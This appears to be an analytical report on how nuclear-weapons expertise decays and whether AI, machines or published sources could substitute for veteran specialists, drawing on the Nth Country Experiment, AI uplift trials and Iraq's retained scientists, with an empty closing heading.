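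The laboratories replaced testing with "stockpile stewardship", a program of experiments, inspections and computer simulations meant to keep old weapons working. The anthropologist Joseph Masco, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus, wrote that the program originally aimed to put both the bombs and the bomb makers' knowledge "into a deep freeze at 1992 levels".

Sims thinks knowledge doesn't behave like this. Staff lose some skills, but they now regularly take weapons apart to look for signs of aging, a job known as stockpile surveillance, and learn things about old materials that the original designers never needed to know. Sims argues that the knowledge would disappear within a generation or two only if all weapons work stopped.

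Sims's argument is a good answer to MacKenzie and Spinardi for an armed state. It makes almost no difference for a disarmed one, because disarmament means that all weapons work stops, so the two sides end up with nearly the same estimate of how fast the knowledge fades. Inspectors could still use the argument to look for permitted work that resembles weapons work, since it would keep some of the skills alive. For instance, a country that kept a team to study the aging of explosives would lose these skills more slowly than one that closed everything.

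### What happened when countries tried to keep or recover a skill

The end of American nuclear testing offers something closer to a measurement of how fast weapons knowledge fades. In 1993 President Clinton required the Department of Energy to remain able to conduct an underground test within 24 to 36 months of an order. In effect, the government was trying to preserve a cadre of people who could do the work. As Ritchie recounts, the laboratories kept staff at the Nevada test site, ran exercises and maintained a roster of retired people with testing experience.

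The US government paid to preserve its skill in nuclear testing, but had little success. A 2021 study by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory found that the test teams had dispersed long ago, first-hand knowledge had atrophied, and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. In 2016, only 24 years after the last test, John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, wrote that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

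Hopkins, however, was describing a full scientific test. In 2017 the Department of Energy estimated that it could carry out a simple test in 6 to 10 months if the government waived some of the usual rules, while a test to develop a new capability would take 60 months. The department has never had to prove this, because the testing moratorium was still in force in July 2026, according to GAO. But if the estimate is roughly right, the United States has mainly lost the ability to learn from an explosion, which a state rebuilding a small arsenal might not care much about.

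Ritchie uses the testing case to explain what would make disarmament hard to reverse. In "weak decline", a country stops using a technology but keeps the materials, skills and institutions, and can reassemble them fairly easily. In "strong decline", so many of these have decayed or disappeared that the country would have to start almost from the beginning. American testing was meant to stay in weak decline but drifted toward strong decline. Ritchie concludes that we should be wary of claims that a disarmed country could keep its weapons complex permanently ready, because the people, the equipment and the political will to pay for them would all tend to diminish.

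Weapons knowledge fades slowly at first. Research on other abandoned technologies, cited by Ritchie, suggests that almost nothing disappears completely in the early years. Skills are lost as people retire or change careers and as records go missing. Ritchie also accepts that no disarmament can be totally irreversible, and that a state willing to do whatever rearming required would probably succeed. Ritchie calls the analysis speculative because no established nuclear power has yet disarmed.

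Manufacturing knowledge has also been lost. In the 1980s a plant in Tennessee made a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for a submarine-launched warhead. Congressional auditors reported in 2009 that when the government needed more of it in the 2000s, few records of the process remained and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. Workers followed the old method as well as they could, but the product was not right. According to a Los Alamos account, the original process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient that modern purification removed. The problem delayed the warhead's refurbishment by about a year.

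The original Fogbank workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have warned anybody about it, although the case is often told as a story about losing veterans. They might have noticed sooner that something was wrong, but it took chemical analysis to find the cause. As a rough guide, recovering one forgotten step of one process after about two decades took months or a few years in a country that still had its laboratories and budgets.

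Restarting production of the plutonium core of a warhead, known as a pit, has taken much longer. The United States stopped making pits in quantity in 1989, when it halted production at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado. In the late 1990s, officials expected to need at least 12 years to set up the work elsewhere, but apart from a small batch around the late 2000s, the effort produced little until the 2020s. Salem (2026), in *EnergySec*, reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Congress in April 2026 that Los Alamos had "just begun" production.

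Much of the delay of nearly forty years had causes other than lost know-how. Rocky Flats had serious environmental and safety problems, governments put off paying for a replacement, and the designers of a second plant in South Carolina fell behind schedule. GAO found that, as of April 2026, the responsible agency still had no estimate of the program's full cost that met GAO's standards. Even if every machinist from Rocky Flats had still been available, they would have had no building to work in, and nobody can say how much sooner the work would have started.

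Britain offers a small piece of evidence that skills can survive a pause. AWE, the company that makes British warheads, carried out several critical trials in the year to March 2025, some of which it had not performed for more than a decade, according to its *Annual report and financial statements* (2025). The report does not describe how much staff had to relearn, and a company's annual report is unlikely to dwell on problems. AWE had also stayed open throughout, so staff still had colleagues to ask and newcomers had a working organization to join, which would not be the case in a disarmed country.

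Even the largest weapons complex has trouble keeping track of the skills it needs. The American agency in charge is working on five warhead programs at once, and its officials call this their busiest period in three decades. Its sites estimated the scientific and engineering staff they would need over the next 20 years, and the agency collected those estimates. But GAO found that it had not fully assessed the funding this would take and, at the time of the audit, had no plans to do so. An inspector in a disarmed country would have to identify the specialists who mattered with far less information, and the government providing it might want to conceal some of them.

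## Can purchased machines, simulations or AI replace experienced people?

Tracking specialists would achieve little if a state could do without them. It might work from published documents, buy machines and software with the skill built in, or ask an AI model for the advice a veteran would give.

### A bomb designed from the library

In the spring of 1964, Livermore began a secret project to find out whether physicists with no weapons experience could design a nuclear bomb from unclassified sources. It was called the Nth Country Experiment because officials wondered which country would be next to get the bomb. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that publishes declassified records, David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the work soon after finishing their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year for a regular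 job at the laboratory.

The participants had to avoid classified information and could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because the laboratory's managers feared that an experienced designer might give something away with a raised eyebrow. The managers evidently took tacit knowledge seriously.

The physicists still had help that a new nuclear state would lack. Livermore's computers ran the team's calculations. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) reports that the physicists described each test they wanted in writing, and anonymous bomb designers worked out the result and sent it back. A real program would have to do most of this testing itself.

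The laboratory expected the project to take one year, but it took the physicists three years of part-time work. They chose an implosion bomb partly because it was a more interesting problem, and thought they could have finished a gun-type design much sooner. Two reviewers called this a logical choice for a scientist, but said a government might care more about quick results. The simplest kind of design would therefore probably take less than three years.

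Nobody built the physicists' bomb, so it could be judged only on paper. After they gave their last briefing, the veteran Livermore designer James Frank told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of the Hiroshima explosion. The design was apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. But the team did not have to shape plutonium, cast explosives or find out why a part had failed, jobs that gave the Soviet and British programs so much trouble. Its plan assumed that the country would have explosives plants, workshops and several hundred people to produce the plutonium.

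The experiment tested only whether newcomers could design a bomb, not whether they could make one, so it does not fully support the conclusion in Nautilus that the limiting factor was fissile material and not know-how. The newcomers were also unusually able. When officials asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

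The experiment is still strong evidence against concentrating verification on designers. American weapons designers trained for years, but three beginners produced a credible first-generation design in about three person-years. If a disarmed state could do the same, inspectors would gain little from tracking its best theorists and more from tracking the people who had made the parts.

The Livermore physicists considered their own design credible without a test, but saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed were more inclined to think that explicit knowledge was enough for the step to hydrogen bombs. But those designers knew how that step worked, while the physicists at Livermore were newcomers and were guessing.

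### How few people could build one?

In *Nuclear Theft* (1974), the former Los Alamos designer Theodore Taylor and the law professor Mason Willrich wrote that a few people, "possibly even one person working alone", could conceivably design and build a crude bomb within weeks if they already had the fissile material and explosives. Taylor was campaigning for better protection of nuclear materials, and the warning supported his case.

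Taylor was also one of the most gifted designers Los Alamos ever had, which makes his opinion less reliable on this point than it seems. Like some of the hosts in Collins's laboratories, he may not have noticed how much he knew, and so may have underestimated how hard it is to build a bomb. The Livermore physicists spent years on their design alone, although they had chosen a harder one. Decades later Selden said that a terrorist group could "certainly" build a nuclear weapon, but only if its members were very skilled and had a lot of resources.

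Taylor gave a more cautious analysis in *Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1987), which he wrote with J. Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and three other Los Alamos veterans. They put the minimum number of specialists at three or four, and possibly more.

Even the cautious version is a problem for personnel verification, because three or four people with the right civilian training would not appear on a list of former weapons scientists. But Taylor and the others were discussing a single crude device made from stolen material. A state that wants an arsenal has to produce its own material and make the same weapon repeatedly, and no program on record has done this with a handful of people.

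### Skill in machines and software

Buying a machine can save its owner from learning a skill. Cyclotron builders once went to Berkeley for help, but Dennis points out that a company can now buy a sophisticated particle accelerator for industrial work. The manufacturer's staff still need to know how to build accelerators, but customers only have to learn how to operate them.

Buyers also come to depend on the manufacturer. A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who ran a nuclear smuggling network, apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it, and argues that the country would have depended on its supplier for all the skills needed to assemble a weapon. Libya had already bought advanced conventional arms that its own forces could not operate. The nuclear system never arrived in full, so this argument was not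 tested, though Iraq's large purchases of equipment also support it. According to Dennis, Iran apparently went beyond buying equipment and brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor, which suggests that it did not expect equipment to provide everything it needed.

Weapons designers' computer codes are the nearest thing to black-boxed judgment, because a copy contains some of the experience gained from past tests. In Dennis's view, this is what made the case against Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist whom the government accused in 1999 of mishandling such codes, so serious. (Lee pleaded guilty to one count, and prosecutors dropped the other 58.)

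Stealing a code would not give a foreign team a feel for when to distrust it. Even the American designers trusted their codes too much during the testing moratorium, and a foreign team would be more likely to make this mistake because it could not easily consult the codes' authors. The mistake would matter less if the team only wanted to copy a bomb that had already worked.

Newcomers also have two advantages that inspectors cannot remove. The first is knowing that somebody else has succeeded, which lets a team treat each failure as a mistake to find and correct. "We knew it could work," Dobson said of his team's advantage over the scientists of the 1940s. Dobson's team also credited the second, the large technical literature published since 1945.

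Inspectors can count specialized machines, but ordinary factories everywhere have computers and general-purpose machine tools. Once a skill is built into these, inspectors cannot learn much by counting the machines or listing the people who used to do the job by hand.

### Can AI teach laboratory skills?

A machine does one job, but an AI model can answer questions about whatever has just gone wrong, as an experienced colleague would. The best evidence on whether such answers help comes from biology, where researchers worry that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons.

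AI models are good at answering troubleshooting questions. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on such questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. AI models can also help beginners with tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested two groups of novices, one of 10 people and one of 47, on written, multiple-choice and programming tasks. Those who used AI models were about four times as accurate as those who did not.

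The results were very different when novices had to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest controlled trial so far. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had almost no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of the time with some safety filters turned off. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that together resembled the production of a virus.

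In the AI group, 5.2 percent (four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (five people) in the group with only the internet. A difference of one person does not show that AI made people worse. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks and tended to get further before stopping. In growing cells, for example, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

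The trial was too small to settle the matter because far fewer people completed the core tasks than expected. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of the AI group would do so. However, more than half of the novices with only the internet managed cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. This fits Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge, since a video can show a movement that its maker could not describe. It also fits Revill and Jefferson's (2023) argument that communications technology has partly eroded the tacit knowledge barrier in biology. People may now be able to learn from a good video some of what they once had to visit another laboratory to learn.

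A later analysis of the participants' notebooks and AI conversations casts doubt on whether the trial shows that AI can provide facts but not manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examined one task in which participants first had to choose the right materials and method. The original study had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who reached this step as choosing correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

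About half of these people failed before their manual skill mattered, often because the AI had given them bad advice. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, and expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit.

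The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been more positive about AI's usefulness in the laboratory. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute's conclusion that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. This is compatible with the trial, in which some people with AI succeeded. But the conclusion doesn't establish how many successful novices needed the AI, and novices in the trial's control group sometimes did surprisingly well without it.

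Some laboratory skills can be learned quickly. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, estimates that people can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks and learn to carry out a written procedure reliably in weeks or months, but need years to learn to diagnose undocumented problems. The three work at SecureBio, which wants governments to worry more about biological risks, but their estimates agree well with the rest of the evidence. Most of what a veteran could teach a newcomer in the first few months is probably replaceable, so a state would most want to keep the veteran's judgment about unfamiliar problems.

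### Can AI supply the judgment?

In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested something close to this judgment. They took 20 decisions from the records of biology laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked what experiment the laboratory should do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 percent of the scoring criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. A good scientist might have chosen differently, so even an expert might not get a perfect score.

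The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When the researchers gave them a one-sentence hint, they often turned out to have the relevant knowledge. Like the early copiers of the cyclotron, they had trouble telling what mattered. But an agent that needs only a hint may need only a few minutes of an expert's time, so one expert could supervise work that used to occupy several.

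AI is already replacing some of the work of experienced people in tasks done entirely on a computer. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants tried to make a program that trains AI models run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The experiment was a pilot with a single task, but it compared two AI models, so the saving is in addition to any time the older model already saved.

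Cybersecurity has changed even faster. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial with 157 participants that ended in January 2026. AI gave them no statistically significant advantage, and they almost never solved the harder problems. By June, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues had concluded in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that the models of April 2026 made such attacks possible for many more people, including those without special expertise. The main change was from chatbots that gave advice to agents that could do much of the work, so a novice no longer had to understand the advice well enough to follow it.

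Agents cannot yet take over physical work in the same way. Stanford's James Zou, who has built automated virtual laboratories, told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that robots can handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that automated laboratories can be extremely expensive. Hall also describes a survey of 637 scientists in which 44 percent said the main bottleneck in their research had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments. The survey may have overrepresented frequent AI users, but the shift makes sense, because when ideas and calculations can be produced faster, projects have to wait for the people who can test them.

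In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, had engineers and optimization algorithms compete to tune a simulated manufacturing step at the lowest cost. The engineers did better at the start, when there were many possible settings to try, while the algorithms were much cheaper near the end, when only fine adjustments remained. The best approach was for an experienced engineer to begin and an algorithm to finish, which halved the cost compared with using engineers alone. The algorithms were much simpler than today's AI models, but a simulated step is also much easier to adjust than a real factory.

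### A smaller cadre

AI might also preserve a veteran's skill after the veteran has gone. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) used AI models to put the tacit knowledge of experienced tutors into words, and gave the guidelines to novice tutors. The weapons designer who could not write a textbook might have passed on more of his knowledge through a model given decades of his notes and design reviews. Tutoring is an easy case, however, because tutors work mostly in words. Weapons specialists also need to know how a casting should look or feel, which a model cannot learn from a transcript.

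None of these studies involved nuclear weapons, and biology is an imperfect substitute. A biologist can often repeat a failed experiment cheaply, while a mistake with plutonium may waste material that took months to produce. Still, AI would probably reduce the number of people needed for design and calculation, which the Livermore physicists had already shown to be small. It would probably also help new machinists and explosives workers through early training, but there is no good evidence yet that it can replace experienced ones.

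Faster training with AI would make personnel verification harder even if a cadre remained necessary. A list of veterans stays useful for longer if their successors need ten years of training. If AI cut that to two or three years, a government could leave its known specialists in civilian jobs and train new ones, and inspectors would have to watch for students and apprentices who had never worked on a weapon.

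## Did Iraq's retained scientists keep a nuclear weapon within reach?

Iraq is probably the best-documented case of a state that lost its nuclear equipment and kept its experts. American-led forces bombed its nuclear plants during the 1991 Gulf War, and inspectors destroyed most of what was left. The scientists stayed on under Saddam Hussein for another 12 years, and many inspectors and analysts warned that they could restart the program. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, investigators could check these warnings by searching the sites, reading the surviving files and questioning the scientists.

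### What Iraq had built by 1991

Iraq first planned to make plutonium in a reactor bought from France. Israel bombed the reactor in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start, and Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. The Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*, part of the 2004 report by the American-led team that investigated Iraq's weapons after the invasion, describes how a research office of no more than several hundred people in 1982 grew into a program of several thousand by early 1991. The program came to concentrate on two enrichment methods, one using powerful magnets to separate the lighter uranium atoms from the heavier ones and the other using centrifuges.

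The centrifuge team made slow progress until August 1988, when German engineers came to Baghdad with European design data, which the Iraqis immediately copied. Several more German engineers became involved over the next two years, and European firms agreed to supply equipment and manufacturing technology. Albright and Hamza (1998), in *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program*, report that inspectors later considered foreign help the key to the team's progress. (David Albright is an American physicist who had taken part in an inspection, and Khidhir Hamza wrote the original plan for the Iraqi program.) The Germans brought both documents and experience, so we cannot tell from this episode which mattered more.

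When the program stopped in early 1991, the team had one centrifuge running on a test stand. The magnetic plant was producing micrograms of enriched uranium, although Iraq had planned two such plants that would each make 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year.

Iraq had no finished weapon design. A 1988 plan called for a first implosion weapon by the summer of 1991. Iraq's engineers had completed one set of the electronics that fires the explosives, but the uranium pieces they cast were of relatively poor quality, with voids and impurities. The design they were closest to finishing was about 120 centimeters across, but the missile meant to carry it had room for only 70 to 80. IAEA inspectors later concluded that Iraq could have finished a design for a nuclear explosive, though not for a missile warhead, by the end of 1991 if it had overcome certain technical problems. Iraq had bought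 a great deal of equipment, but MacKenzie and Spinardi report that its main weakness was a lack of skilled personnel.

In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq tried a shortcut to a nuclear weapon. The leadership ordered the program to take highly enriched uranium from research reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring, and to build one weapon within six months. The program no longer had to produce all its own material, yet it was several months behind schedule when the bombing began five months later. The Iraq Survey Group lists problems with designing the weapon, recovering the uranium and linking centrifuges together to enrich some of it further. The program lacked enough competent designers, chemists and centrifuge engineers, or at least enough time for them to learn.

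Poor management may explain as much of the delay as missing skill. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) summarizes a book based on archives and fieldwork, and describes scientists who spent days in meetings blaming one another for delays. In 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam Hussein a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. By 1987 they could see they would miss the date, but nobody was willing to tell him. Saddam eventually put his son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, in charge. Kamel threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, but never did. Sims would probably say the program had thousands of specialists but too little of the knowledge that lets groups work together.

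Braut-Hegghammer still thinks that Iraq would most likely have acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. Iraqi physicists who spoke to the Associated Press (2003) were much more dismissive, and one compared the effort to "building sand castles". But they spoke a few months after a war that the United States had justified by citing Iraq's weapons, and they had good reason to make the program sound hopeless. Either way, the veterans who worried inspectors in the 1990s had never finished a bomb. They knew how to do only parts of the job and had done some of those badly, so they were well behind the British scientists who came home from Los Alamos.

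### Why inspectors worried about the people

After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons program and told the IAEA to dismantle it. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a compilation by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that inspectors used explosives to destroy more than 50,000 square meters of floor space and destroyed or disabled more than 1,900 pieces of equipment. By February 1994 they had removed all the weapon-usable material they knew of.

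Iraqi officials at first denied having a weapons program, and they concealed much of their work on centrifuges and weapon design until Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995. They then handed over a large collection of documents and equipment and said that Kamel had hidden it without the government's knowledge.

By 1998 the IAEA saw no sign that Iraq could still produce weapon-usable material in any practical amount. It also warned that the program's experienced staff remained in Iraq as "a considerable intellectual resource". The agency took this expertise into account in planning its long-term monitoring, but responded mainly by looking harder for any plants where Iraq would have to use it. Inspectors visited sites without notice, checked records and equipment, and sampled air, water and vegetation. Interviewing staff at their workplaces was one technique among many.

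None of this could establish what Iraq intended. *Letter dated 3 December 1997 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1997) forwarded notes of a briefing at which the head of the IAEA's Iraq team asked when, "if ever", Iraq had abandoned its ambition to rebuild the program. Iraq had given useful details of how it had broken up the program and reassigned the departments to permitted work, but it was reluctant to discuss why Kamel had kept the forbidden items. The briefing also mentioned the danger that Iraq might acquire weapon-usable material directly and so not need to build a plant, which would seriously challenge the monitoring system.

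Albright and Hamza went further than the IAEA and called the cadre Iraq's "core asset". They wrote that the government kept its weapons teams together through force and intimidation, and that the teams appeared to be about as large as before the war. They also believed the scientists had continued design work and small experiments in secret, which inspectors would have found hard to detect.

The IAEA periodically interviewed more than a hundred of these scientists. Albright and Hamza considered this inadequate because government minders sat in on the interviews and the Iraqis filmed them, which let officials study how much the inspectors knew. The practice went back to the first inspections. One inspector, asked why nobody had insisted on privacy, said, "We just did not think about it." Hamza himself had been told to avoid the inspectors if they discovered his former role and, if he had to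 talk to them, to claim that he remembered nothing.

Conditions like these can also lead an interviewer to dismiss a true answer. The head of the centrifuge program once tried to convince Albright that the first plant would have taken years to finish. Albright gives this as an example of being "fed a line", but the same article estimates that Iraq had been a few years away from an operating plant.

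Albright and Hamza wanted the United States to support lifting sanctions only if Iraq let key scientists leave with their families. Albright's organization, the Institute for Science and International Security (1997), had urged the UN to demand something similar a year earlier. Albright and Hamza predicted that resettling a few dozen people would devastate Saddam's ability to rebuild. However, Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, cited a CIA figure of more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians and thought that probably a few hundred of them were key. Losing a few dozen would cripple such a program only if nobody else could replace them, and Albright and Hamza themselves reported that Iraq's universities were training a new generation.

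### What would have taken the longest?

Albright and Hamza estimated how long Iraq would need in several situations, assuming that inspectors did not discover the work.

| Iraq's starting point | What it would still have to do | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| It has obtained fissile material and has continued weapons work since 1991 | Finish a device | 2 to 12 months |
| It has done no weapons work since 1991 | Restart the work and finish everything except the fissile material | More than a year |
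| It has tested its centrifuge and bought all the equipment and materials | Build the centrifuges and make the first 10 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium | 2 to 3 years |
| It has no centrifuge factory | Buy equipment, build the factory, finish testing, build 1,000 to 2,000 centrifuges, produce uranium gas to feed them, and make the first 10 kilograms | 3 to 7 years |

The estimates weaken the claim that the scientists were the core asset, at least for weapon designers. If Iraq had to build a centrifuge factory, its designers would have had three to seven years to do work that might take them a little over one. Even if they had all emigrated, their replacements might have caught up before the uranium was ready. Beginners at Livermore had produced a credible design, although Iraq's replacements would also have had to learn to make the parts.

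Iraq would have lost more time if its centrifuge engineers had left, because they worked on the slowest task. Any effort to verify people in Iraq should therefore have started with them. But a centrifuge plant also needs imported machinery and a large supply of uranium gas. Albright and Hamza thought inspectors would be more likely to detect a secret plant if they focused on imports, because Iraq would have to buy several key items abroad.

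Weapon designers would have mattered most if Iraq had bought fissile material on the black market. Iraq would then not have had to wait for a plant to produce the material, and a team that could build a device in two months would have been far more dangerous than one that needed three years. Albright and Hamza thought two months was more likely if Iraq obtained highly enriched uranium. They concluded that other countries had to concentrate on keeping the material away from Iraq because it could finish a device so quickly.

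Even with a ready design, Iraq would have needed to develop or buy a different part to start the bomb's chain reaction. The prewar design used a small radioactive source containing polonium. Any polonium that Iraq had hidden would have decayed by 1998, and Iraq could not make more because its research reactor no longer worked. The designers presumably still remembered how the old part worked, but they could not have made a working one without new polonium.

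The two-month estimate also depends on the claim that Iraq had continued its weapons work. Albright and Hamza state as fact that after the war the weapons scientists worked eight hours a day, six days a week, running computer simulations of the explosion and developing better explosives. They do not say how they know this. Hamza left Iraq in 1994, so he could not have seen the later work himself. They cite Scott Ritter, a former UN inspector who said that Iraq had the components for three weapons, but concede that at least three of Ritter's four sources disputed the story.

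The Iraq Survey Group later judged that Iraq had done no work on nuclear weapon design since 1991. A smaller discrepancy is that the article calls Hamza the former head of the weapons work, whereas the Iraq Survey Group gives this role to the scientist Khalid Ibrahim Sa'id, though the two may have held it at different times. Hamza was certainly an insider in the early program, and much of the article's description of those years agrees with other accounts. His account of the 1990s does not match them, so "more than a year" is a better estimate than two months of how close the designers were.

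### Where the scientists went

By the autumn of 2004, the Iraq Survey Group had about 1,750 staff and had visited some 1,200 suspected weapons sites. It concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear program in 1991, and it found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it. But Saddam had said he wanted to keep the program's "intellectual capital", and senior Iraqis told investigators they assumed he would start again once sanctions ended.

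In 1992 the government began to move the scientists, often in whole groups, into the Military Industrial Commission, which ran the state's arms and engineering companies. Chemists from several parts of the program ended up at the company Ibn Sina, where they purified phosphoric acid by methods similar to those used to extract uranium. Other scientists took laboratory equipment to universities and taught there. According to Albright and Hamza, nuclear scientists also helped get refineries, telephone exchanges and power stations running again after the war.

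The investigators couldn't tell whether the government was saving these skills for a future weapons program or simply needed good engineers. Either way, the work would have preserved some of the skills, but some jobs were closer to weapons work than others. The chemists kept doing something close to their old job, while the Iraq Survey Group found no sign that anyone had learned to cast and machine highly enriched uranium, which the program had not mastered before the war.

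Iraq also had trouble keeping its scientists, even though it was a police state. In 1997 a new director of the Military Industrial Commission abolished the extra pay for veterans of the nuclear program. A former scientist at the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, the country's civilian nuclear agency, said many people left the agency in 1999 because conditions were so bad. Saddam then raised salaries there and forbade the scientists to leave their posts.

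Saddam took a growing interest in the veterans and called them "my people". The director of the Military Industrial Commission recalled an order from 2001 or 2002 to keep nuclear scientists together at the civilian agency so they would be available for new projects. Yet when the agency's chairman asked for its former researchers back around March 2001, Saddam refused because the arms companies needed them, so he was willing to leave much of any weapons team he was holding in reserve scattered.

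Some of Iraq's skilled personnel did not stay. In March 2003, shortly before the invasion, IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that the agency had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. He added that industry at most of the sites had deteriorated substantially, partly because many skilled Iraqis had left over the previous decade.

Two scientists had also kept documents and equipment. Mahdi Ubaydi, who had run the centrifuge program, gave the Americans centrifuge components and a complete set of workable blueprints, which he is said to have hidden at his home in 1991. Kamel reportedly approved this, and Saddam's son Qusay reportedly confirmed the order in 1992, but nobody had contacted Ubaydi about it since. A scientist from the magnetic separation program had hidden technical reports, foreign patents and some equipment near his own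 home.

Iraq is an unusually good test of whether knowledge alone keeps a weapon within reach, because it had Ubaydi's blueprints as well as the man who had directed the work and many of the engineers who had done it. According to the Iraq Survey Group, to restart the work Iraq would still have had to redevelop and test its manufacturing methods, build thousands of centrifuges, learn to operate a plant, and produce tons of uranium gas. The engineer who had designed one of the prewar centrifuges told investigators that he did not believe such a complicated effort was possible in Iraq in 2002.

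### Intact teams in a declining program

David Kay, a former UN inspector, was the first head of the search. In *Statement by David Kay on the Interim Progress Report*, Kay (2003) told congressional committees in October that some of the program's key technical groups had "remained largely intact" inside the Military Industrial Commission. These groups worked on technologies with both nuclear and other uses. Some of the scientists believed the government had preserved their groups so it could restart the program, but none could produce an official order or plan. An expert close to the IAEA complained to Reuters, in a story carried by Arab News (2003), that Kay's findings rested largely on statements and opinions.

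A year later, the Iraq Survey Group concluded in its final report that Iraq's ability to rebuild the program had "progressively decayed" after 1991. Kay's statement was about which people still worked together, while the report's conclusion was about how far they were from a weapon. Both can be true, since a group of chemists could stay together for 12 years while their former plant was in ruins.

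In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2005), Charles Duelfer, who succeeded Kay, told senators that a nuclear weapon, unlike a chemical or biological one, requires thousands of knowledgeable scientists and a large physical plant. Iraq's government had tried to keep its scientists employed, but the team decayed anyway, and the time Iraq would have needed to build a weapon tended to increase while sanctions lasted.

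It is hard to say how much of this decline came from scientists losing their skills. The Iraq Survey Group wrote that Iraq's intellectual capital had decayed, and blamed a weak economy and years spent on other work. But it did not measure anyone's skill, and nobody had tried to enrich uranium again and found that they had forgotten how. The destruction of the plants would have lengthened the time to a bomb even if every scientist had kept their full skill. Iraq therefore shows that a program can decline while many of its specialists remain, but it is weak evidence about how fast tacit knowledge fades.

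The interviews also call for caution because many witnesses were in custody, and Duelfer said their mixed motives made it very difficult to recognize the truth. The lack of written orders proves little, because Saddam's officials learned to anticipate what he wanted without being told. The physical evidence is much stronger. A secret enrichment plant would have needed buildings, machinery and uranium, and investigators who could go wherever they liked found no sign of one.

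The UN banned Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons outright but allowed it to have missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometers, so its missile engineers could continue to design, build and test them. In the missile chapter of the same final report, the Special Advisor to the DCI (2004) judged that this freedom had kept scientists and technicians employed and the manufacturing base largely intact. By 2002 Iraq had supplied its military with two new missiles, and its engineers had plans or designs for three others with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometers.

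The missile engineers also had help from Russian specialists and at least 380 imported engines, so their own experience does not explain all of this. Still, they had spent the decade making missiles while the nuclear scientists purified acid and repaired power stations. The work specialists are allowed to practice, and the equipment they practice on, probably matter more than whether they stay in the same company.

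A small group of experts can be enough for other weapons. Duelfer estimated that a biological weapons program needed perhaps a couple of dozen, who could put together a production line from simple civilian plants. Chemical weapons needed hundreds of scientists, though only a few dozen had the top expertise. Iraq could have made mustard gas again within months, partly because it had expanded its ordinary chemical industry. Experts were most of what Iraq needed for biological weapons, but only a small part of what it needed for nuclear ones.

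### What inspectors would have learned by watching the scientists

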